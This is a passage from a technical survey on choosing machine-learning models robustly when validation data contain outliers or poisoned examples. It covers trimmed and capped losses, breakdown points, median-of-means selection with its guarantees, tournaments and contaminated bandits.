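The robust candidate fits the sound readings perfectly but scores worse on squared error because it is further from the faulty ones. In *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, Chi and Scott (2018) make the same point about classifiers: a good robust model gives outliers unusually large losses, so its total loss makes it look worse than it is.

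More validation data may not help. Werner (2024), in *Robust Statistics meets elicitability*, simulated a linear regression in which 5% of the noise came from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean. On test data with the same noise, average squared error could not separate the true coefficients from an ordinary least-squares estimate, and at some sample sizes the true coefficients scored slightly worse. A robust training method gave similar results. With this noise, the expected loss does not exist, so the average does not converge as the sample grows.

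### From Härdle to Leung

Härdle showed in 1984 that squared-error cross-validation fails with outliers. Wang and Scott proposed absolute error for curve fitting in 1994, and Ronchetti, Field and Blanchard used robust cross-validation to choose linear models in 1997. In 2005, Leung supplied a proof missing from the earlier work on cross-validation and also made a direct comparison.

The task was to choose a bandwidth, which controls how widely a fitted curve averages over neighbouring points. Leung generated 257 points around a sine wave, fitted every curve with a robust method, and varied only the loss used in cross-validation. One alternative was the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows linearly beyond a threshold *c*. The table shows how many of 100 runs chose a bandwidth within 20% of the best one.

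| Points with much larger noise | Squared error | Absolute error | Huber loss, *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 54 | 53 |
| 10% | 33 | 61 | 60 |
| 20% | 20 | 67 | 62 |

The robust losses did not worsen selection on clean data here. The threshold mattered, though. With *c* at 1, the Huber loss succeeded in only 38 runs at 20% contamination. On 118 real readings of dissolved solids in a Florida canal, squared error gave a bandwidth of 450 days and both robust losses gave 1,450. A few extreme readings had caused squared error to favour a rougher curve, although nobody knows the right bandwidth for those data.

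Leung proved that, with enough data, the robust score equals a constant plus a fixed multiple of the true average error. Neither the constant nor the multiple depends on the bandwidth, so the same bandwidth minimizes both the score and the true error, whichever robust loss the developer picks.

The proof assumes that errors above and below the true curve are equally likely, which is false for many real quantities. Suppose 90 of 100 insurance customers claim nothing and ten claim $1,000 each. One model predicts $100 for everyone, which is right on average, and another predicts zero. The first has the lower mean squared error (90,000 against 100,000), but the second has the lower mean absolute error (100 against 180), and an insurer who used the second model to price policies would go bankrupt. The arithmetic is much the same as with the faulty readings, except that the extreme values here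 are genuine.

### What each score withstands

Robust statistics measures an estimate's resistance to corrupted data by its breakdown point, the smallest share of examples that someone must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. *Robust Multi-Model Subset Selection* (Christidis and Cohen Freue, 2025) gives this standard definition, which dates from 1983. Oh's breakdown point for leaderboards was instead the share of examples whose removal reverses a ranking. The table applies the standard definition to scores on 1,000 examples, where *e* is a prediction error and *c* is a threshold.

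| Score | Formula | Breakdown point | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average loss | 0.1% | Nothing |
| Capped mean | Average of min(loss, *c*) | None, since it never exceeds *c* | The part of each loss above *c* |
| Huber | Average of *e*²/2 up to *c*, then *c* × (size of *e*) − *c*²/2 | 0.1% | Some of the extra weight that squaring gives large errors |
| 5% trimmed mean | Average of the 950 smallest losses | 5.1% | The 50 largest losses |
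| Median | Middle loss | 50% | How large the losses on either side are |
| Median absolute deviation | Median distance of *e* from the median *e* | 50% | The same, plus any constant bias |
| Tau-size | *s* × √(average of min((*e*/*s*)², *c*²)), where *s* is the median size of *e* | 50% | The part of each error above *c* × *s* |

The median absolute deviation and the tau-size are robust scale estimates, which measure the typical size or spread of the errors. The median absolute deviation, like some versions of the tau-size, first subtracts a central value from the errors. It is therefore zero for a model that always predicts exactly 10 units too high, so a developer who uses it must check for bias separately.

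*Stable and Robust Hyper-Parameter Selection Via Robust Information Sharing Cross-Validation* (2024) lists the median absolute error and the tau-size as common choices for robust regression. *Robust subset selection* (2020) reports that analysts using the trimmed mean typically discard a cautious 25% or 50% of the squared errors.

The breakdown point describes a single score, but model selection depends on the difference between two. One faulty reading can make the average Huber loss or absolute error as large as an attacker likes, yet both losses protect the ranking fairly well. In the example with predictions of 10 and 15, a faulty reading of 110 gives the ordinary candidate an advantage of 975 under squared error, and a reading of 1,010 gives it an advantage of 9,975. Under absolute error the advantage is 5 both times, because it can't exceed the difference between the two predictions.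 An attacker who can also choose the inputs can look for ones where the predictions are far apart.

The median has the opposite weakness. Suppose candidate A's 1,000 losses are spread evenly from 0 to 0.400 and B's from 0 to 0.408, so A's median is lower by 0.004. Replacing one example can raise A's median by 0.0004 and lower B's by about as much. Five well-chosen replacements can therefore put B ahead, even though it would take 500 to push either median out of the range of genuine losses.

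### Versions in use

Mishra and Müller (2019), in *Robust regression with compositional covariates*, remove suspicious validation examples separately for each candidate. Their method tunes the strength of a penalty in models that relate gut bacteria to health measurements:

1. Train the candidate on nine of ten parts of the data, and measure the typical size of its training errors after allowing for the outliers it identified.
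2. Predict the tenth part and divide each error by that size.
3. Calculate the median absolute deviation of these scaled errors, and drop every example whose scaled error is more than twice as large.
4. Take the standard deviation of the remaining scaled errors. The score is its distance from 1.
5. Repeat for the other parts, average the ten scores, and choose the candidate with the lowest average.

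The last two steps reward consistency between training and validation errors rather than accuracy. A candidate with typical errors of 5 units in both training and validation gets a score of 0, while one with errors of 1 unit in training and 1.2 in validation gets 0.2. The method is therefore a poor way to compare models of different designs.

For two-class classifiers, Chi and Scott use the squared difference between the label and the predicted probability as the loss. They take the median loss in each of ten folds, then the median of those ten numbers. If an attacker can concentrate the bad examples in particular folds, the breakdown point falls from 50% to about 25%, because spoiling half of the examples in half of the folds is enough. Assigning examples to folds at random makes this unlikely.

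The median loss is a poor score for classifiers. Suppose one classifier gives the correct class a probability of 99% on 60% of the examples and is wrong on the rest, while another gives the correct class a probability of 90% on 95% of the examples. Their median squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.01, so the first classifier scores better despite being wrong 40% of the time. Under 0-1 loss, every classifier with an error rate below 50% has a median of zero, so the median can't distinguish between them.

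A robust score also can't make up for a training method that isn't robust. Chi and Scott used robust cross-validation to tune three methods on ten simulated datasets, each with 500 examples, 100 of them outliers. Their robust method found 46 to 49 of the 50 variables that mattered. Ordinary logistic regression found at most 15, and a support vector machine with a modified loss found at most four.

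Christidis and Cohen Freue use the tau-scale, a version of the tau-size, in five-fold cross-validation to choose three settings at once, including how many training examples each model may ignore. They tested the whole method with up to 30% of the examples contaminated. However, they centred the range of values they tried for the number of ignored examples close to the true contamination rate, which a developer would not know.

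A different difficulty arises when the candidates were trained with different robust losses. Each loss has its own scale, so the developer needs one fixed score for all of them. Eguchi (2025), in *Robust inference using density-powered Stein operators*, describes a suitable one for models that assign a probability density *p* to each example:

γ-loss = −(1/γ) × log(average of *p*^γ) + (1/(γ + 1)) × log(∫*p*^(γ+1))

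The second term doesn't depend on the validation data. An example to which a candidate assigns almost no probability adds almost nothing to the average in the first term. If such examples make up 5% of the set for every candidate, and γ is 0.5, each candidate's score rises by about 0.10 and their order stays the same. Since a model's score changes with γ, the developer must score all candidates with the same γ, whatever value each used in training. Eguchi also proposes a robust cross-validation scheme for choosing γ. In Eguchi's experiments, a positive γ could stabilise the estimates under targeted contamination, but γ = 0 remained better on clean data when the model was of the right kind.

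Trimming has the most direct evidence. *A High-dimensional M-estimator Framework for Bi-level Variable Selection* (2019) compared trimmed with ordinary squared error in cross-validation. Trimming selected variables better when the noise included extreme values and slightly worse when it didn't. *Outlier-robust neural network training* (2023) scored neural networks on contaminated validation data after discarding the largest 10% of losses. The scores correlated strongly with error on 10,000 clean test examples.

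In cross-validation, trimming each fold separately is risky. In 2010, Khan and colleagues proposed trimming each fold and averaging the results, but Werner points out that one fold with too many bad examples is enough to ruin the average. Suppose 40 of 1,000 examples are bad, and the developer trims the five largest losses from each of ten folds. This removes 50 losses, but at least one fold will almost certainly contain more than five bad examples. Pooling all 1,000 left-out losses and trimming the largest 50 avoids the problem.

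All these studies concern outliers rather than an attack on model selection, and nobody has tested a robust score against MOSHI. The attack relies on high losses, so trimming a larger share of the losses than the attacker has poisoned would probably weaken it. Even at the lowest poisoning rate in the published tests, that means discarding over a tenth of the losses. If the attacker has replaced the whole validation set, no way of combining the losses can help.

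### When the worst losses are real patients

Suppose two candidate models diagnose disease from 1,000 scans, 30 of which come from patients with a rare condition. Candidate A has a log loss of 0.25 on every scan. Candidate B has a log loss of 10 on the 30 scans from patients with the rare condition and 0.10 on the others.

| Score | A | B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.397 | A |
| Mean, each loss capped at 6.9 | 0.25 | 0.304 | A |
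| Mean, each loss capped at 4.6 | 0.25 | 0.235 | B |
| Mean after trimming the worst 1% | 0.25 | 0.30 | A |
| Mean after trimming the worst 5% | 0.25 | 0.10 | B |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.10 | B |

Trimming 5% gave the right answer if the 30 scans were poisoned, since B is better on every genuine scan. But if the scans came from real patients, trimming removed the evidence that B gives their correct diagnosis a probability of about one in 22,000. The losses are identical in both cases, so the developer can't distinguish them using the losses alone.

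The choice of cap can decide which model wins. A wins with any cap above 5.1, and B with any lower one. With the cap at 4.6, as in the earlier example, a model that gives the right diagnosis a one-in-22,000 chance is penalized no more than one that gives it a one-in-100 chance. A cap can also be so low that different models get the same score. In an example from Werner, every reading lies 10 to 20 units from the true line. If the loss stops growing at an error of 5, moving the line up or down by as much as 5 units doesn't change its score.

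Choosing by accuracy avoids most of this. A gives the correct diagnosis a probability of about 78% on every scan, so it gets all 1,000 right, while B gets 970. If the 30 scans B gets wrong were poisoned, choosing A would lose no accuracy, since both candidates are right on the other 970.

Trimming does not make selection by accuracy more robust. If A has 80 errors and B has 100, trimming 50 from each leaves 30 and 50, which is the same gap, so an attacker still needs to replace only 11 examples to put B ahead. Trimming preserves the order as long as each candidate has more errors than the developer trims. In the scan example, neither candidate has more than 50 errors, so trimming 50 removes all of them, including B's 30, and produces a tie.

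### Keeping rare groups in the score

Trimming each candidate separately also scores the candidates on different examples and leaves out each one's worst failures. If a candidate fails badly on 50 of 1,000 examples, trimming its worst 5% removes all 50 failures from its score. If the developer instead removed the same 50 examples for every candidate, chosen without regard to this candidate's errors, that would remove only two or three of its failures on average.

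As with screening, the candidates' own losses shouldn't determine which scans to remove. Ranking scans by the sum of A's and B's losses would put the 30 rare scans at the top of the list, and B would win again. It is better to use the losses of a separate reference model trained on trusted data. If that model has learned the rare condition, the rare scans will have ordinary losses and stay in the set, while scans with false labels will have high losses. If the trusted data contain no patients with the condition, the reference model will make the same mistake as B.

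Werner tested a similar procedure, which trains a robust model and removes the test examples on which that model has the highest loss. In theory, removing exactly the bad examples makes the comparison fair. Werner argues that removing some genuine examples as well would only increase the amount of data needed, but this is true only if the removed genuine examples resemble the ones that remain. The simulations used gross outliers and set the trimming rate equal to the contamination rate, yet the comparison often failed even in simple settings.

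Separate scores for important groups deal with the problem more directly. Here the loss on the rare scans is 0.25 for A and 10 for B, a difference that is visible whatever the overall average is. Checking the 30 scans takes an hour and a half at the three minutes per example assumed earlier. If the scans are real, the developer can reject any candidate whose loss in that group exceeds a limit fixed in advance. The group scores need verified examples because small groups are easy to poison. Replacing three of the 30 scans can shift the group's accuracy gap between two candidates by 20 percentage points.

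Chi and Scott recommend running ordinary and robust training side by side, since a disagreement between them can reveal something about the data. Similarly, if the mean and the trimmed mean select different candidates, the developer should inspect the trimmed examples before choosing. Agreement is weaker evidence about the data, because poisoned examples with unremarkable losses affect both scores.

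## Selecting by median of means

Scoring a model by the trimmed mean or median of its losses on single examples protects the choice from extreme losses, but it can also ignore genuine losses that matter. Median of means is a compromise that averages the losses within blocks of examples and takes the median of the block averages. An extreme loss can then distort only the average of its own block, and genuine losses still count toward the averages of theirs. The estimator dates from the 1980s. *A MOM-based ensemble method for robustness, subsampling and hyperparameter tuning* (Kwon, Lecué and Lerasle, 2018) turned it into a selection rule and proved a guarantee for squared error.

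### The rule

1. Take examples that played no part in training the candidates, and divide them into *V* blocks of equal size.
2. For each pair of candidates, calculate the average difference between their losses in each block.
3. Take the median of these *V* averages as the result for that pair.
4. For each candidate, note its worst result against any rival.
5. Choose the candidate whose worst result is the least bad.

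Suppose 90 examples are split into nine blocks of ten. Candidate A's loss is 0.1 lower than B's on every clean example, but 50 higher on every bad one. The table shows the outcome when every bad example is in a different block.

| Bad examples | Mean of all 90 favours | Blocks favouring B | Median block favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A by 0.1 | 0 of 9 | A by 0.1 |
| 1 | B by 0.46 | 1 of 9 | A by 0.1 |
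| 3 | B by 1.57 | 3 of 9 | A by 0.1 |
| 4 | B by 2.13 | 4 of 9 | A by 0.1 |
| 5 | B by 2.68 | 5 of 9 | B by 4.91 |

One bad example is enough to reverse the mean, but reversing the median takes five. Making the bad examples more extreme wouldn't help the attacker, because a block that already favours B counts only once. The five must also be in different blocks, which happens only 29% of the time if the developer assigns examples to blocks at random after any tampering. The fast version of the rule by Kwon and colleagues uses consecutive stretches of the dataset as blocks, so a developer who uses it should shuffle the data first.

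Step 4 is necessary because the pairwise results can form a cycle. C might beat A by 0.02, A beat B by 0.10, and B beat C by 0.05. Ordinary averages can't produce a cycle, but medians can, because the median may come from a different block in each comparison. The rule chooses A, whose only defeat is by 0.02.

*Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2016) compares candidates in pairs. It avoids the simpler method of calculating a median of means for each candidate and choosing the lowest, because the separate estimates are hard to control mathematically. Pairing also helps in practice because a block of unusually hard examples raises both candidates' losses, and much of that increase cancels in the difference.

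### How many blocks to use

Using more blocks protects against more bad examples, but smaller blocks have noisier averages. If the losses are skewed, the median of those averages can also be far from the true mean. In the insurance example from the previous section, the model that predicts $100 for everyone has the lower mean squared error, but the model that predicts zero does better on the nine customers in ten who claim nothing, so the median over very small blocks can favor it.

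Within a block, the $100 model wins if more than 5% of the customers made a claim. The table shows how often this happens with 1,000 customers, and roughly how many blocks can be bad while the correct model is still chosen.

| Customers per block | Blocks | Clean blocks favouring the $100 model | Bad blocks withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 41% | None |
| 10 | 100 | 65% | 23 |
| 25 | 40 | 73% | 12 |
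| 50 | 20 | 89% | 8 |

With blocks of five, the rule chooses the wrong model even without an attacker. Blocks of ten withstand the most bad examples here, but the best size depends on how skewed the loss differences are. The developer can only estimate that skew from data that may be contaminated.

Blocks bring no such benefit under 0-1 loss. Suppose A alone is right on 4% of examples and B alone on 2%. About 73% of blocks of five then contain no example on which the two differ, so the median difference is zero and they tie. Larger blocks avoid the tie, but an attacker then needs to reverse only just over half of them and can start with those where A's lead is smallest. This may take fewer changes than reversing the overall count. Ordinary averaging already limits each example's effect under 0-1 loss, as Lecué and Lerasle (2017) note in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, so a developer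 who selects by accuracy should count correct answers across the whole set instead of using blocks.

### The guarantee

Kwon and colleagues prove an oracle inequality, which compares the chosen candidate with the one that someone who knew the true losses would choose. A candidate's excess loss is the amount by which its expected squared error exceeds that of the best function in a given class, such as all linear functions. With *M* candidates, the following holds with probability at least 1 − *M*²e^(−*V*/48):

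(1 − *a*) × excess loss of the chosen candidate ≤ (1 + 3*a*) × lowest excess loss among the candidates + 2*b*

where

*a* = 8χ²√(2*V*/*N*) + 2√2 × ε

*b* = 64*V*σ²/(*N*ε)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *N* | Number of examples in the whole dataset, including those used for training |
| χ | A limit on how heavy-tailed the functions' outputs are; never below 1, and about 1.3 if the outputs are normally distributed |
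| σ² | A limit on the noise; equal to its variance if the noise is independent of the inputs |
| ε | Any positive number; a smaller one reduces *a* but increases *b* |

The factor *a* is how far the rule may fall short, as a proportion of the best candidate's excess loss, and *b* is a fixed allowance for noise. Both shrink as the dataset grows relative to the number of blocks.

The theorem requires squared loss and clean examples that are independent draws from one distribution. The bad examples can be anything. The clean data may be fairly heavy-tailed, since the conditions involve only second and fourth moments (averages of squares and fourth powers). There are also three conditions on numbers:

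- *V* must be at least three times the number of bad examples.
- *V* must be at most *N*/8.
- Each candidate must train on fewer than *N*/4 examples, and the blocks for comparing two candidates must exclude the training examples of both.

The proof shows where the factor of three comes from. Bad examples can spoil at most a third of the blocks, so at least two-thirds are clean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average in any clean block has at least a 7/8 chance of being close to the true difference. By Hoeffding's inequality, at least three-quarters of the clean blocks will very probably have averages this close. Three-quarters of two-thirds is half, which is enough to keep the median close. Requiring this for every pair of candidates at once introduces the factor *M*² into the probability.

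### How much contamination the theorem covers

The conditions on *V* limit the number of bad examples to *N*/24, or about 4.2% of the data. The probability bound also requires *V* to be at least 643 for 180 candidates and 95% confidence, so *N* must be at least 5,144.

Even when these conditions hold, the inequality gives a useful guarantee only if *a* is below 1. This requires *V* to be less than *N*/128, even if χ has its smallest possible value. For normally distributed outputs, *V* must be less than *N*/384, which limits the bad examples to about 0.09% of the data. Using 643 blocks then requires almost 250,000 examples.

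A dataset of a million examples with 643 blocks meets every condition and allows for 214 bad examples. With ε set to 0.05, the theorem guarantees that the chosen candidate's excess loss is at most about eight times the lowest excess loss among the candidates, plus 4.6 times the noise variance. Few developers would find this bound reassuring, but its constants are probably far from the best possible. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that the rule works in principle than for calculating a safety margin.

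The limits are a little less strict if the developer trains the candidates on separate data. *N* is then just the size of the validation set, and every example can go into a block, so the blocks can be up to four times as large as the theorem's minimum. Reworking the proof with these larger blocks raises the 0.09% to about 0.35%.

### The LASSO experiment

Kwon and colleagues tested the rule on the LASSO, a form of linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero. A single extreme outlier in the training data can ruin a LASSO model. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 examples with 2,000 features, only 20 of which affected the outcome. The number of outliers ranged from 0 to 150. Half were "hard" outliers, with every feature equal to 1 and an outcome of 10,000. The other half followed the same relationship as the clean data but had heavy-tailed noise, so they could still be useful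 for training.

To produce the candidates, the researchers divided the data into eight parts, and separately into 16 smaller ones. They trained a LASSO on each of the 24 parts with each of seven penalty strengths, making 168 candidates. Selecting a candidate therefore meant choosing both a penalty strength and a training sample. With up to 15 outliers in the data, at least one of the 16 smaller parts contained none.

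They compared the candidates with *V* set to 40, for which the theorem allows 13 outliers. In practice, with up to 48 outliers, the chosen model had the same average error as the best of the 168 candidates, and with up to 56 it was still reasonably good.

The hard outliers, which were only 24 of the 48, probably explain much of the difference. If these were spread at random, they would have spoiled about 13 of the 40 blocks in a typical comparison, well short of a majority. The theorem must hold even in the worst case, in which every outlier is harmful and spoils a different block.

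The result for 13 or fewer outliers also rests on the experiment alone. With 168 candidates and 40 blocks, the theorem's lower bound on the probability is far below zero, and it would be below zero even with two candidates. With only 1,000 examples, no permitted number of blocks would fix this.

The experiment doesn't show how much the median contributed. Kwon and colleagues compared the candidate they selected with the best of the 168 candidates and with the best LASSO trained on all the data, but not with the candidate that had the lowest ordinary average loss. Training on small parts of the data may account for much of the advantage over the full-data LASSO, which had a larger error than the best candidate whenever there were outliers. But selecting by ordinary average loss would probably have worked badly here, since an outcome of 10,000 produces squared errors of around 100 million.

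Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, compared choosing settings by the median of means and by the plain mean of the validation loss. On heavy-tailed data, the two methods led to models with similar performance. They also point out a circular problem, which is that robust estimates of the mean have settings of their own, such as the assumed share of bad examples, that a developer has to choose first. For contaminated data they propose a different tournament, based on Scheffé's method for comparing probability distributions.

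### Computing cost and smaller training sets

The rule needs little extra computation once the candidates have made their predictions. A direct implementation could need separate blocks for every pair, which means about 21 million block averages for 180 candidates and 643 blocks. Kwon and colleagues reuse one fixed set of blocks and skip any that overlap with either candidate's training data, which reduces the number of averages to at most 8*VM*/3, or about 309,000. The rule then takes the median for each of the 16,110 pairs, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

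A more serious drawback is the limit on training data. No candidate may train on a quarter or more of the dataset, and those in the LASSO experiment used an eighth or a sixteenth. Neural networks usually become noticeably less accurate with so little data. A developer could retrain a model with the winning setting on the full dataset, but that includes the bad examples, and the theorem doesn't cover the retrained model. The best setting can also depend on the amount of data. For the LASSO, the ideal penalty is proportional to 1/√*n*, so a penalty chosen on an eighth of the data is about 2.8 times too strong for the full dataset.

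The rule of Kwon and colleagues scores the actual model that the developer will use, since the selected model is not retrained. This is an advantage over cross-validation. *Stable and Robust Hyper-Parameter Selection Via Robust Information Sharing Cross-Validation* explains that robust training objectives can have several local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves. Training with the same setting on different parts of the data can therefore produce quite different models, and a cross-validation score may not describe the final one.

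A developer with a separate, clean training set, as in the MOSHI experiments, avoids the limit on training data altogether.

### Poisoning rates of 10% and above

At 10%, the lowest poisoning rate in *Moshi Moshi?*, a set of 1,000 validation examples would include 100 bad ones. These could spoil 100 blocks, so a clean majority would need more than 200 blocks, with fewer than five examples in each. More data doesn't help, because at a fixed poisoning rate the number of bad examples grows with the set. Random assignment helps only slightly, because a block of six has a 53% chance of being clean, but a block of seven has only a 48% chance.

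A majority of clean blocks may not be enough either. Suppose A's loss is lower than B's by 0.1 on average, and the differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With blocks of four, A has the lower mean loss in only 58% of clean blocks. If the attacker spoils 100 of 250 blocks, A leads in about 87 of the 150 clean blocks, while B leads in the other 63 and all 100 spoiled blocks. On average, A would still lead in most blocks only if the attacker spoiled no more than about 34.

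The rule is therefore better suited to handling a few extreme examples than an attack on the scale of MOSHI. Kwon and colleagues didn't test it on neural networks or against a deliberate attack on model selection, and their theorem covers squared loss, not the log loss that classifiers commonly use.

### Attackers who choose what to replace

The theorem of Kwon and colleagues assumes that the clean examples are independent draws. An attacker who can read the whole set can break this assumption by replacing the examples that most favour A. The remaining examples are genuine but no longer a random sample.

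de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, study this stronger attacker for the simpler problem of estimating one mean. An attacker who replaces *k* examples can change at most *k* block averages, so the median can move by at most *k* places in the original ordering. The number of blocks must be more than twice the number of bad examples. With a suitable number of blocks, and a share α of up to 40% bad examples, the error is at most a constant times

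standard deviation × (√(log(2/δ)/*n*) + √α)

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and *n* is the number of examples. The first term shrinks with more data, but the second doesn't. At a poisoning rate of 1%, √α is 0.1, so the guaranteed error stays on the order of a tenth of a standard deviation, however large the dataset. No other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor if all the developer knows is that the variance is finite.

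The same argument should work for model selection if the developer fixes the candidates beforehand. The loss differences between each pair of candidates are then a single list of numbers, so the developer can apply the result to every pair. De Juan and Mazuelas don't prove this extension, and their constants are large.

They also show that median of means can have a larger error than a trimmed mean. If the data are skewed but extreme values are very rare, the best possible error for median of means is of order α^(2/3), while a trimmed mean achieves a lower order, α log(1/α). If the data are symmetric, using many small blocks can reduce the error of median of means to order α. A developer would have to know the shape of the loss differences to use this. The trimmed mean needs no such adjustment, but its proven tolerance is lower, at 13% bad examples.

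### Median-of-means tournaments

Lugosi and Mendelson developed their tournaments to choose one function from a large, possibly infinite class, such as all linear functions of the inputs. They divide the data into three parts:

1. Use one part to estimate how far apart each pair of functions is, and call off matches between functions that are too close to separate.
2. Play the remaining matches on another part. The function with the lower average squared error wins a block, and a function that wins more than half the blocks wins the match. Any function that never loses goes through.
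3. Use the last part for a different kind of match among the qualifiers, which finds one whose expected loss is close to the lowest possible.

The main benefit is that large errors are unlikely when the data are heavy-tailed. For a linear model with *d* coefficients, *n* examples and noise with standard deviation σ, the probability that the tournament's error exceeds a constant times σ√(*d*/*n*) falls exponentially as *d* grows. For ordinary least squares, the best general bound is this same quantity divided by the allowed probability of failure, so reducing that probability from 10% to 1% makes the bound ten times larger.

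This theorem assumes independent data with no attacker, although Lugosi and Mendelson describe the procedure as insensitive to even a large number of atypical examples. With a short list of trained candidates, the matches are easy to run, but a cycle of defeats could leave no candidate unbeaten. Choosing the candidate whose worst comparison is least bad always produces a winner. Lecué and Lerasle proposed this approach for training models, and *A remark on "Robust machine learning by median-of-means"* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2017) discusses their claim that it performs as well as a tournament.

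### Rho-estimation

Baraud, Birgé and Sart developed ρ-estimation, which compares probability models instead of average losses. It measures the difference between two distributions by the Hellinger distance, whose square is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If 1% of the examples come from another distribution, the squared distance between the clean and contaminated distributions is at most about 0.005, however extreme those examples are.

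According to Lecué and Lerasle, ρ-estimation handles grossly wrong inputs as well as wrong outcomes. Regression with the Huber loss, by contrast, can fail completely if even one input is badly wrong. But ρ-estimation requires a statistical model of the data, and nobody knows how to compute the estimator efficiently in general. Kwon and colleagues say that a related selection procedure by Baraud is extremely efficient for linear regression with normally distributed noise, but that its tests may be hard to compute for other learning problems. This makes it impractical for choosing among most neural networks.

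### Contaminated bandits

The methods above use a fixed set of examples, but a developer who pays for each new label may prefer to stop scoring poor candidates early. In best-arm identification, each candidate is an "arm", and the developer decides which arm to sample next. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) studies a version in which each sample has a probability ε of coming from an arbitrary distribution. The aim is to find the arm with the highest true median, because arbitrary contamination makes it impossible to estimate the true mean.

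Even unlimited data can't always identify the best arm. Suppose each arm's rewards are spread evenly over a range two units wide, and a fraction ε = 10% of the samples are bad. The true median can then be anywhere within ε/(1 − ε), or about 0.11, of the apparent one. If two arms' medians differ by less than about 0.22, we can't be certain which is higher.

For arms that are further apart, the cost depends on the effective gap:

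Effective gap = true gap − uncertainty for the best arm − uncertainty for the other arm

The number of samples needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of this gap. If the medians differ by 0.30, the effective gap is 0.08, and the developer needs about 15 times as many samples as with clean data. The algorithm samples every remaining arm once per round and drops any arm whose estimate falls too far below the highest. Altschuler and colleagues prove that no method can succeed with substantially fewer samples.

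They also find that defending against an attacker who sees all the true rewards, past and future, before choosing the bad values takes no more samples than defending against one who chooses them in advance, as long as the bad samples are picked at random. An attacker who can also choose which samples to corrupt makes the problem harder, by at most what they call a "factor of 2".

The median is a poor target for skewed losses such as those in the insurance example. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives two algorithms for finding the arm with the highest mean instead. Both require the true rewards to have light tails, which limits how far a small share of bad samples can hide the mean. As the required confidence increases, the number of samples needed is within a constant factor of the minimum possible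 for one algorithm and within a logarithmic factor for the other.
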